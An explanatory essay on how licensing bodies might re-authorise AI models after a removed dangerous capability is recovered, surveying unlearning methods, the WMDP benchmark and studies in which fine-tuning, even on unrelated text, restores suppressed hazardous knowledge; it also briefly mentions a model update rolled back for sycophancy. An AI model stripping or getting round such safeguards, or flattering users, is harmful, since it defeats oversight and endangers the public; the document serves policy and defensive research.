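# Re-authorising AI models after a removed capability has been recovered

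## Why a recovered capability reopens an authorisation

Some AI developers try to remove dangerous capabilities from a model before releasing it, usually ones that could help someone cause mass harm, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon. Capability removal is any training step meant to make a model unable, rather than unwilling, to do something. A removed capability can return if someone trains the finished model further or alters the numbers it computes while producing an answer. This return is called a recovery, whether or not anyone intended it.

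If someone recovers a removed capability, a public authority that approved the model partly because the capability was gone has to decide whether to refuse to approve it again, demand a more thorough removal, or restrict who gets access. The right choice depends on who recovered the capability, which copy of the model they used, and how much work it took.

### Weights, fine-tuning and internal representations

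A large language model is a file of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that uses them. A typical model has billions of weights, which together determine what it produces for any given input. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly, over a vast quantity of text, until the model predicts the next word well. Everything the model can do, from translation to chemistry, is somewhere in the weights, but nobody can simply open the file, find the part about pathogens and delete it.

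Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of data. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper on how governments might oversee the most capable models, give the example of a general model that someone trains further on labelled samples of propaganda, so that it gets good at spotting propaganda. AI companies often let their customers do this sort of thing. It is also cheap next to the original training. The white paper puts the cost of creating the most advanced models of its day at tens of millions of dollars, while a Stanford team spent under $600 trying to turn Meta's LLaMA model into an imitation of ChatGPT. (The imitation fell short of the original, as later research found.)

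Internal representations are the lists of numbers a model computes between input and output, which hold its intermediate results. Researchers can sometimes tell what such a list stands for. Anderljung and colleagues discuss a model that might represent its user's beliefs internally and then adjust what it tells that user. Someone who runs a model on their own machine can read these lists while the model runs. They can also alter them, which changes the output without changing the weights. So a person who wants to recover a removed capability can either edit the weights or alter the internal representations during a run.

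### Refusal and inability

A commercial chatbot asked how to make a nerve agent will decline, but the refusal doesn't show whether the model could answer. It may have everything it needs to answer, with later training having only made refusal the most likely output. Or it may lack what it needs, in which case a version that never refused would give a confident but wrong answer. Similarly, neither a chemist who has promised not to make explosives nor a person who never studied chemistry will provide any, but only the chemist would become dangerous after a change of mind.

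Ordinary safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of models, relays the argument that this training often acts as a behavioural "wrapper" that leaves the underlying capabilities intact. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that a small amount of further training can remove such safeguards within minutes.

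Capability removal aims to make a model unable to do something, which ought to be a sturdier safeguard than training it to refuse. Developers either keep the relevant material out of the training data or use unlearning, which removes the capability from a model that has already learned it. It is difficult to know whether removal worked, because the model gets the test questions wrong whether the capability is gone or merely hard to reach.

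Trying to recover the capability helps to tell the two apart. If a little further training on loosely related material restores the whole capability, that material is unlikely to have taught it, and the capability was probably in the weights all along. This reasoning fails if the tester fine-tunes the model extensively, because fine-tuning can also teach a capability from scratch. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can at most make this sufficiently onerous.

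Decision-makers need to know the minimum compute, data, skill and time it would take a given actor to restore a removed capability to a stated level. A report that the capability "came back" is of little use to them without those figures.

Whether a model lacks a capability also depends on what it can access, so removing a fact from the model does little if it can look the fact up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a model trained without a dangerous capability may still acquire it from external tools such as online search.

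### What an authorisation decides

A licensing body is the authority that decides whether a model may be released or stay available, whatever its legal form. Its main instrument might be the deployment licence that Anderljung and colleagues describe, which a developer would need before releasing a new model widely. The licence would be "granted and sustained" as long as the developer could show compliance with a set of safety standards. The word "sustained" makes the licence a continuing permission with conditions. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk AI, where other kinds of regulation look inadequate.

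They also sketch how the decision might go. The developer releases a model with no severe risks without special restrictions. If testing finds no severe risks but leaves real uncertainty, the developer monitors the model closely for perhaps a year. A model with some severe risks and some safe uses needs guardrails, such as identity checks on users and limits on fine-tuning. Their example is an assistant that can help create new vaccines but could also, without safeguards, predict which pathogens would escape vaccine immunity. If nobody can control a severe risk with enough confidence, the developer does not release the model.

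A developer therefore has a reason to offer to remove a capability. If it can remove that assistant's pathogen capability and keep its vaccine capability, the model moves into a safer category and reaches more customers under fewer conditions.

Larch is a hypothetical AI assistant for research biologists. Early tests show that it could give real help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Its developer trains the ability out, Larch no longer shows it in the pathogen tests, and the licensing body authorises the model on that basis. The authorisation allows the developer to run Larch as an online service immediately and to publish the weights after a year.

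The licensing body may have accepted only a narrow claim, that the file tested could not do the dangerous thing on the day of the test, or a wider claim, that nobody who gets hold of Larch can cheaply make it do the dangerous thing. The wider claim is the one that matters, because permission to release a model is permission for everything that people will predictably do to it afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues account for this in their lowest-risk category, which requires that severe harm be very unlikely "even assuming substantial post-deployment enhancements", including fine-tuning.

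On the wider reading, an easy recovery contradicts something that the authorisation rested on. A recovery that took a specialist team months and a great deal of computing power might not, because the licensing body may have allowed for that possibility when it authorised the model. Recovery is therefore a reason to review the authorisation, but it does not determine the outcome. This review is called re-authorisation, a new decision on a model already authorised, made because the model or the evidence about it has changed.

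### Open-weight and hosted models

A provider can withdraw or repair a hosted model after release, because the model stays on the provider's machines and people use it over a network. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, change and run.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluation found that the new one was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If someone had found an equally bad fault in that model, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it, but every existing copy would have kept working.

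A hosted provider also has safeguards outside the weights, such as input and output filters and monitoring for misuse. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave the filters off. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates ways of governing AI models in use, finds that controls in the surrounding software can survive a change to the weights, unless the person who changed the weights also runs that software. With open weights, that person usually does. The case for approving an open release therefore has to rest on the weights themselves. Refusal training is also in the weights, but it can be removed quickly, so the case depends mostly on the capability having been removed, and a recovery that takes few resources seriously weakens it.

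The two kinds of model are less distinct than the definitions suggest. Many providers of hosted models sell fine-tuning as a service, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites work in which researchers used that service to remove the guardrails from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model. Weights also leak. In February 2023 Meta shared LLaMA only with researchers who applied for it, but Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted the weights on several websites within a week.

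One advantage of open weights is that outside researchers can test whether a removal holds without asking permission, so a failure is likely to become public sooner. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with enabling independent safety research on a system close to the frontier. *The Open-Weight Paradox* goes further, arguing that restricting access may undermine safety. That may be true of openness in general, but it does little to help a body that has just approved a particular set of weights and learned that the removal was shallow.

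### Three ways for Larch to regain the capability

Suppose that four months after the approval, an independent laboratory that holds Larch's weights under a confidentiality agreement fine-tunes its own copy and recovers the pathogen capability. Only the evidence has changed since the approval. The authorised Larch has the same weights and the same users, and nobody has come to harm. Customers of the online service cannot repeat the laboratory's work if the service offers no fine-tuning, but anyone can try once the weights go public in eight months.

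Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the risk assessment whenever significant new information about a model's capabilities emerges, and do a lighter version about every three months regardless. The recovery of a removed capability is significant new information. They also warn that changing how a model is made available may only be possible before the model has spread, so it is easiest to act as soon as the recovery is discovered.

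Now suppose that no laboratory looks for the removed capability. A hospital-software firm licenses Larch and fine-tunes it on laboratory records to improve its reports. The firm has no interest in pathogens, but some of the removed capability returns anyway. Casper and colleagues list benign fine-tuning among the changes that can bring out harmful behaviours and capabilities, even in models that are relatively safe as supplied. The firm is a downstream modifier, meaning someone other than the original developer who changes a model and uses or distributes the result. Larch's own developer could cause the same accident with a routine update. The hospital now has a different model from the one the licensing body tested, and the approval describes only the tested model.

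The hospital firm would have little reason to check for pathogen knowledge, so someone has to require the check. *Beyond Training* rates mandatory reporting of evaluation results as adequate against fine-tuners of every skill level, because a fresh test shows how far the changed model has drifted from the original. The paper treats licensing as not applicable to fine-tuners, who do their work before deployment. That seems fair for a person working alone, but too hasty for a firm that sells the fine-tuned model to hospitals.

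In the last version of the story, the year passes without incident and the developer publishes the weights, as the authorisation allows. A few weeks later, an anonymous group restores the capability and posts its version on a model-sharing site. This is repurposing, which means putting a model to a use that its authorisation excludes. The developer has done nothing new, and the group never held a licence. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Restoring a removed capability should be harder than disabling safeguards, but people already modify open-weight models and have channels for distributing them. The licensing body can still set terms for the developer's next model, but it cannot recall the published weights of Larch.

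### No rule for this case

No law or licensing body is known to have a rule for exactly this case, in which a developer removes a capability to win authorisation and someone then recovers it. The gap is clearest in the United States. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, but *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes these as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They create no licence that could be reopened. Proposals in Congress would add evaluations before deployment and ways to suspend dangerous systems, but Tam's *United States*, a guide for AI developers and their business partners, reports that none has become law.

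Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act comes closest of these to a true licence. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and AI companies would need a charter that comes up for reapproval every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that the framework has not yet been introduced as a bill, and ten years would be a long time to wait before reviewing Larch again. In Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), one sponsor describes the planned SAFE AI Act's emergency authority as covering models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A result from a locked laboratory would probably not meet that standard.

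European, British or Chinese law may contain a closer match, and a licensing body there should check before it assumes that no relevant law exists. As *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains, the EU's AI Act makes a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system its provider. That could cover the hospital firm, but not a laboratory that tests an unchanged Larch.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal with no legal force, is the closest match. It treats authorisation as a continuing state, which a regulator could suspend or revoke after a material incident, when evidence turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete, when the system changes beyond its approved scope, or when the regulator updates its thresholds. The laboratory's finding fits the evidence ground, and the hospital firm's version of Larch fits the scope ground. The anonymous group's version is harder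 to handle, because the regulator could revoke the developer's certificate on the ground that its original evidence was incomplete, but the downloaded copies would still run without one.

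## How capabilities are removed from a model

Larch's developer trained the model on everything, including the texts that teach the pathogen capability, and then changed the weights to remove that capability. The developer could instead have kept those texts out of the training data. Both approaches can produce the same score on a test of dangerous knowledge, but what remains in the weights can be very different.

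### Filtering the training data

The main difficulty with filtering is the volume of data. Training datasets hold hundreds of millions of documents or more, and running a program that can distinguish dangerous virology from a school biology lesson on all of them takes a lot of computing power.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered training documents in two stages to save computing power. A program first searched every document for terms on a list, which had been built with a language model from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and were kept without further checks. Many harmless documents mention pathogens, so a classifier, a small model that sorts texts into categories, then read the other 8% and let the harmless ones back in. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing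 power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge and clearly worse on hazardous biology. When the biology test didn't show them answer options to compare, they did no better than chance.

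A filtered model has not learned the removed material, but it can still use that material when it is supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, and the filtered models did well when each question came with a research abstract that contained the answer. The researchers also added deliberately false biology to the training text to try to make the models' ignorance more durable, but this brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores. They suspect that even false biology helped the models guess which answers looked right.

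The developer has to choose the filter before training, so if it later finds that the filter missed something, the only full remedy is to train the model again. Outsiders also have little information for checking the filtering. By 2025 several leading developers had said that they filter for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that gave precise details of what it had removed or how it had evaluated the result. However, filtered models resist later tampering much better than models that have been through unlearning.

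### Forget sets and retain sets

Unlearning starts from a finished model and two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should no longer be able to produce. The retain set contains examples of what it should still produce. The developer trains the model to do worse on the forget set and as well as before on the retain set.

Training works by adjusting the weights to make a number, called the loss, as small as possible. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, write the general loss as

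$$\mathcal{L}_u = \mathcal{L}_f + \lambda \mathcal{L}_r$$

The forget term $\mathcal{L}_f$ is small when the model does badly on the forget set. The retain term $\mathcal{L}_r$ is small when the model still does well on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain term counts. If $\lambda$ is zero, a model that produces gibberish for every input has a low loss. If $\lambda$ is very large, training barely changes the model.

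The oldest choice for the forget term is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards. Ordinary training makes each passage more probable, and gradient ascent makes the passages in the forget set less probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $D_f$ is the forget set, $x$ is a prompt from it, $y$ is the text that follows, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that text, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set. The loss has no lower bound because the logarithm has none. Cutting the probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss by about 4.6, and cutting it from 0.01% to 0.0001% lowers it by the same amount again. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss long after the text has become very improbable, and the continuing changes to the weights damage the model's other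 capabilities.

The retain term limits this damage. It can be the ordinary training loss on the retain set, or it can measure how far the model's next-word probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Researchers have also changed the forget term. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) compares the probability of a forget-set passage with the probability that the original model gave it, and its loss flattens as the new probability falls. Ren and colleagues report a proof that models diverge exponentially more slowly under NPO than under gradient ascent. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) drop a forget-set word from the forget term entirely once the model is sufficiently uncertain about it. Their method also raises the weight on the retain term whenever performance on the retain set falls. They tested it on fictitious authors, published books, news articles and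 private data, so its value for removing pathogen knowledge is still unknown.

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) use a different method in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*. They estimate how much each possible change to the weights would alter the model's output across the whole retain set, then choose the change that suppresses the forget set most for the least effect on that output. They also point out that developers often don't know which training texts produced a broad capability. If someone wants their personal data removed from a model, the developer may know which documents to put in the forget set, and the ideal result is clearly a model that behaves as though it had never trained on them. A forget set for Larch, however, would be a sample of papers about dangerous pathogens, and the developer would have to hope that whatever suppresses the sample also suppresses the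 rest. McKinney and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that their own method achieves this.

### Disturbing internal representations

The forget term can apply to the model's internal representations instead of its output. The best-known method of this kind is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). RMU remains a standard point of comparison. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) measures its new method against RMU.

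A language model processes text in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token, which is a word or part of a word, and passes a new list to the next layer. These numbers are called activations. RMU picks one layer and trains the model so that hazardous text always produces roughly the same meaningless activations there. Its forget term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

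In this formula, $x_f$ is a passage from the forget set, $L_f$ is its length in tokens, and $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the list of activations for token $t$ in the model under training. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction of length one, which the developer draws once and keeps fixed. The number $c$ scales it, so the target $c\,\mathbf{u}$ lies some distance from zero. The double bars with the small 2s give the squared distance between the activations and the target. The whole term is the average squared distance, which training reduces.

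Suppose the layer held only two numbers per token. It produces $(3, 1)$ for a token in one hazardous sentence and $(-2, 4)$ for a token in another, and the target is $(6, 8)$. The squared distances to the target are 58 and 80. Training reduces both until the layer produces something close to $(6, 8)$ for each token. The later layers then receive nearly the same input for both, so they cannot produce the right continuation for either except by luck.

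The retain term keeps the rest of the model in place:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $x_r$ is a passage from the retain set, $L_r$ is its length, and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is what the original model computes for the same token. The term is zero when the two models compute the same values and grows as those values diverge. RMU minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ corresponds to $\lambda$ in the general loss.

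RMU works even though its target is random and has no meaning. Li and colleagues suggest that it works because it makes the activations on hazardous text unusually large, which later layers have trouble processing. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) reports that the randomness leaves the model with low confidence in every next word, so it produces nonsense or wrong answers. Adaptive RMU, a variant described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), scales the target to the size of the original activations.

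But the target has to stay fixed. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to any given direction. If the developer drew a new target at every step, training would pull the activations in a series of unrelated directions, and they would end up roughly where they began.

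Dang and colleagues also tested a close variant of RMU that pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a direction associated with truthful answers. The hazardous-knowledge score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, nearly as far as with a random direction. Its score on one test of truthfulness rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. A push towards truthfulness seems unlikely to delete facts about pathogens. A better explanation is that the push adds a strong, irrelevant signal that drowns out those facts.

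RMU also changes little of the model. Li and colleagues found that updating three neighbouring layers was enough, so the weights in all the other layers stay the same. If any of those unchanged layers helped store the hazardous knowledge, the model still contains their part of it.

RMU can also remove knowledge it was meant to keep. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the retain set, because a retain set close to the forget set tended to teach the hazardous material again. The resulting model lost introductory virology and basic computer security as well as the hazardous material. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) measured this kind of loss in a controlled test. They taught a small model the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 fictitious people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them and keep the subjects. RMU removed the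 occupations, but accuracy on the subjects fell from 99% to 19%.

Their own method, PINT, kept the subjects at 97%. It trains the activations in the last layer to carry no information about the next word in the forget set, without forcing them all to the same point. An assistant for research biologists needs this precision because most of its customers' questions are about topics close to what the developer wants to remove.

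### WMDP and the general-knowledge score

Li and colleagues published RMU together with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the benchmark researchers still use to evaluate it. WMDP has four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* reports 3,668 questions, and another version reports 4,157. Random guessing scores 25% on average.

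The questions are proxies because a public test of real weapons knowledge would be dangerous. Experts wrote questions about topics that lead up to the hazardous knowledge, are closely related to it or form one component of it, and removed any they judged too sensitive. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions private and tested Zephyr-7B on them. Its accuracy on the private and public questions was similar both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public questions are a useful proxy for hazardous knowledge. However, they test only factual knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could know every answer and still be unable to plan the work.

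Researchers usually report WMDP beside MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. Successful removal lowers the WMDP score to about 25% and leaves the MMLU score unchanged. Older methods did not do both well. LLMU, for example, lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP biology score only from 63.7% to 59.5%, but lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 44.7%. The figures below are percentages before and after unlearning. The RMU results come from Li and colleagues, and the PINT result comes from Shkabrii and colleagues.

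| Model | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | RMU | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | RMU | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | PINT | – | 53.0 → 27.6 | 75.2 → 75.0 |

These are large drops with little apparent loss of other abilities, but the MMLU average can hide a large loss in a single subject. If all 57 subjects counted equally and a model's score in virology fell from 60% to 25%, the score expected from guessing, its average would fall by only 0.6 points. A licensing body that wants to know whether Larch is still useful to biologists would need separate scores for the biology subjects.

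WMDP scores can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. They therefore made a harder set of 868 questions by removing every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They also made a set in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others.

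The longest-answer trick also affects how to interpret the RMU results. A model that had never been trained on text about pathogens could still have learned how multiple-choice tests work, and might score noticeably above 25% on the original questions. Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% after RMU, well below the score the trick alone would give. This suggests that RMU disrupted the model's handling of anything that resembled a hazardous question, including its use of test-taking habits. The result doesn't prove this, because nobody knows how much Zephyr-7B relied on such habits before RMU.

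### Erased or suppressed

Even a flawless multiple-choice test could not establish that the knowledge has gone. Let $k$ be the share of questions whose answers are somewhere in the weights, and let $e$ be the share of those answers that the model expresses when someone asks in the ordinary way. If the model guesses on everything else, its expected score is

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}\,k\,e$$

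Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% on biology, or 637 correct answers per 1,000 questions. If it expressed all the knowledge in its weights, then $e = 1$ and $k$ is about 0.516, so the weights would hold 516 of the answers. The model would guess the other 484 and get a quarter of them, 121, right.

Suppose unlearning brings the score down to exactly 25%, or 250 correct answers, which is what the model would get by guessing. The 516 answers may be gone ($k = 0$), or they may all still be in the weights with none reaching the output ($e = 0$). The test cannot distinguish these cases because it measures only the product of $k$ and $e$, which is zero in both. A score slightly above chance is just as ambiguous. After RMU the model scored 31.2%, which is equally consistent with 83 surviving answers, all of them expressed, and with 516 surviving answers, of which the model expresses 16%.

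Someone who wants the capability back must teach the erased model 516 answers. The suppressed model still contains the answers, so recovery only requires removing whatever is blocking them, which fine-tuning can often do.

Li and colleagues looked for suppressed knowledge in the unlearned model. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from the model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They then ran an automated search for prompts that would extract the answers to two hazardous questions. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. These results rule out the easiest ways of recovering the knowledge. However, neither test changed the weights, and Li and colleagues say their work doesn't deal with people who retrain an open model.

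Another way to test removal is to plant something in the training data and check whether any trace of it remains afterwards. Shkabrii and colleagues planted random noise and used a statistical test to detect its effect on how the model responds to further training. The PINT method made the noise undetectable while preserving 91% of the model's usefulness, compared with 63% for the best of six other methods, which included RMU. Passing such a test is better evidence of erasure than a low quiz score, but noise is far simpler than a capability, and Shkabrii and colleagues warn that passing current tests does not prove the information is beyond recovery.

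In their survey, Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or only to suppress its expression. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as removal and RMU as suppression, but add that many methods designed for removal may in practice only suppress. They also use "unlearning" broadly enough to include training a model to reply "I don't know", which is a form of refusal, and adding instructions to the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. If a developer writes "we unlearned the pathogen capability" in an application, the licensing body learns very little unless it also knows which method the developer used.

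Ren and colleagues suggest that suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge, whereas data protection law may demand real removal. Relying on suppression is reasonable for Larch's first year as a hosted model, provided the service offers no fine-tuning, but not for the published weights. For example, if the safeguard consisted of instructions in the prompt, the download would not include it.

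## Recovery through fine-tuning

If Larch's developer only suppressed the pathogen knowledge, someone can restore most of it by training the model on a small part of it, or even on text that contains none of it. Unlearning tends to suppress everything in the forget set in the same way. RMU, for instance, pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards one target. Training that reverses this push for some hazardous passages tends to reverse it for passages outside the training data too.

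Fine-tuning can help show whether unlearning erased a model's answers or only stopped the model from expressing them, two cases that look the same in an ordinary quiz. Suppose the weights still hold the answers to half of 1,000 hazardous questions, but the model expresses almost none of them. A tester fine-tunes it on 100 of the questions and then asks the other 900, which were not in the fine-tuning data. If the model now expresses 90% of the 450 answers its weights hold for those questions, it gives 405 answers from its weights and guesses the rest. If unlearning had erased the answers, the model would have to guess all 900.

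### What the training material can prove

A tester can fine-tune the model on the removed material, on related material that leaves out the answers, or on harmless text about something else. Only the last two can show that the knowledge was still in the weights, because a model that regains its score after training on the removed material may have learned it again.

Some researchers have tried to get around this problem by measuring how quickly the model relearns, on the theory that a model recovers hidden knowledge faster than it learns new knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that this measure lacks a reliable baseline, because nobody knows how quickly the same model would have learned the facts if it had never seen them. Some removal methods are also designed to slow fine-tuning, so a model could relearn slowly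 even if every fact remained in its weights.

Related material for Larch might be ordinary virology papers. If the hazardous score jumps after training on them, the tester has to rule out that the papers contained the answers or made them easy to work out. That explanation is much less likely if the training text is unrelated, such as encyclopaedia articles about history. But a model that doesn't recover the capability after training on unrelated text may still recover it after training on related text, so the first result is only weak evidence of erasure.

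The best check is to give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge. If that model still scores no better than guessing, the training material did not supply the answers.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a second world in which it dates from 1949, and a second model trained on that world's texts. If unlearning fully removes the date, the weights of the two unlearned models should not differ in any way that depends on the date. In symbols, removal is complete when

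$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning, and $Y$ for the correct answer. $I$ is the mutual information between $U(\theta)$ and $Y$, which is zero when knowing one does not help you guess the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a test. They collect facts that a person could not infer from one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and make the model unlearn them all. They then retrain the model on about four fifths of the facts and question it on the rest. The retraining data comes from the forget set, but it counts as related material for the facts being tested because it contains none of them.

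They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight Meta model with eight billion weights. The facts came from twentieth-century history, from general-knowledge subjects and from the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. They tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. Their measure is

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

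where both accuracies are for the facts left out of the retraining. For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

The 88% recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be about 57%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so knowledge would account for 40 points of the original score, and the unlearned model would have regained about 32 of them, or 80%.

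Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. In one series of tests, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, but retraining still recovered the unlearned dates. They also tested the copy of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had treated with RMU and published. Retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, so RMU had suppressed a large share of the knowledge without erasing it.

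The test might miss knowledge that a model hides fact by fact, so Deeb and Roger built a model that did roughly this. They taught it randomly generated birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then changed only the second half to suppress some of the birthdays, while training the model to keep answering about other people's. The first half stayed unchanged, so the knowledge was still present. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought it back to 83%. The test therefore works in at least one difficult case where the right answer is known.

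The main exception also involved birthdays. When Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. Most of that 35% could be guessing, since a model that had never seen the birthdays got up to 31.2% right after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge superficially, which makes it easier to remove. If so, a removal method that a developer demonstrates on newly taught facts will look more durable than it would be on what Larch learned in its original training.

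An earlier version of the paper reported that fine-tuning recovered the birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. Replacing the duplicates reversed the result for two of the three methods. A licensing body that receives a recovery result should therefore ask to see the questions as well as the score.

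Knowledge may remain in a model even if fine-tuning fails to recover it. Deeb and Roger expect that their test could miss knowledge if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model.

### Removed, related and unrelated text

McKinney and colleagues used three methods to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, which had scored 64.3% on the WMDP biology questions. The score fell to 30.4% with RMU, to 30.1% with K-FADE (their own Gauss-Newton method) and to 29.8% with ELM, which steers the model towards harmless but fluent answers. To compare all three kinds of training material, they then fine-tuned each of the resulting models separately on Wikipedia text, on non-hazardous biology papers and on a small part of the forget set.

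McKinney and colleagues report that a short period of fine-tuning restored nearly all of the biology performance that the three methods had removed. For the RMU and ELM models, Wikipedia text was enough to restore the original score. The K-FADE model resisted Wikipedia text better but regained its biology performance when trained on the biology papers. McKinney and colleagues conclude that their method does not effectively defend open-weight models, although a provider that keeps control of the weights can re-apply the removal afterwards.

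The Wikipedia result is the most informative, because Wikipedia text is very unlikely to have taught the answers. After correcting for guessing, the RMU model's score of 30.4% corresponds to about 72 known answers per 1,000 questions, and the original score of 64.3% corresponds to about 524. If the model had learned the answers anew, a small amount of encyclopaedia text would have had to teach it about 450 specialised answers per 1,000. It is much more likely that the answers were still in the weights and that almost any further training weakened whatever was blocking them. A routine update to Larch, which would train it on a lot of ordinary text, could have the same effect.

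### Accidental recovery

A licensing body would need to know which harmless data carries the most risk to judge how likely the hospital-software firm is to restore Larch's pathogen capability by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that similar sentence structure matters more than similar topic, although an earlier benchmark, BLUR, supported the view that data on a similar topic carries the most risk.

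Their main experiment uses TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They started with a version of Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, that had learned about all 200, and made it unlearn ten of them. They then tried to recover these ten authors' full names by using two kinds of harmless data. One contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same wording as the questions whose answers the model had unlearned.

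Yoon and colleagues measured recovery as the share of answers that contained the exact full name. After enough unlearning, the model no longer produced the names. Retraining it on questions about the same authors recovered none of them at any stage. Retraining it on similarly worded questions recovered 20% at the first check, 80% at the second and 70% at the last two. Because the ten authors are invented, they could also retrain a model that had never encountered those authors. It scored 0% throughout with both kinds of data, so neither kind revealed the names.

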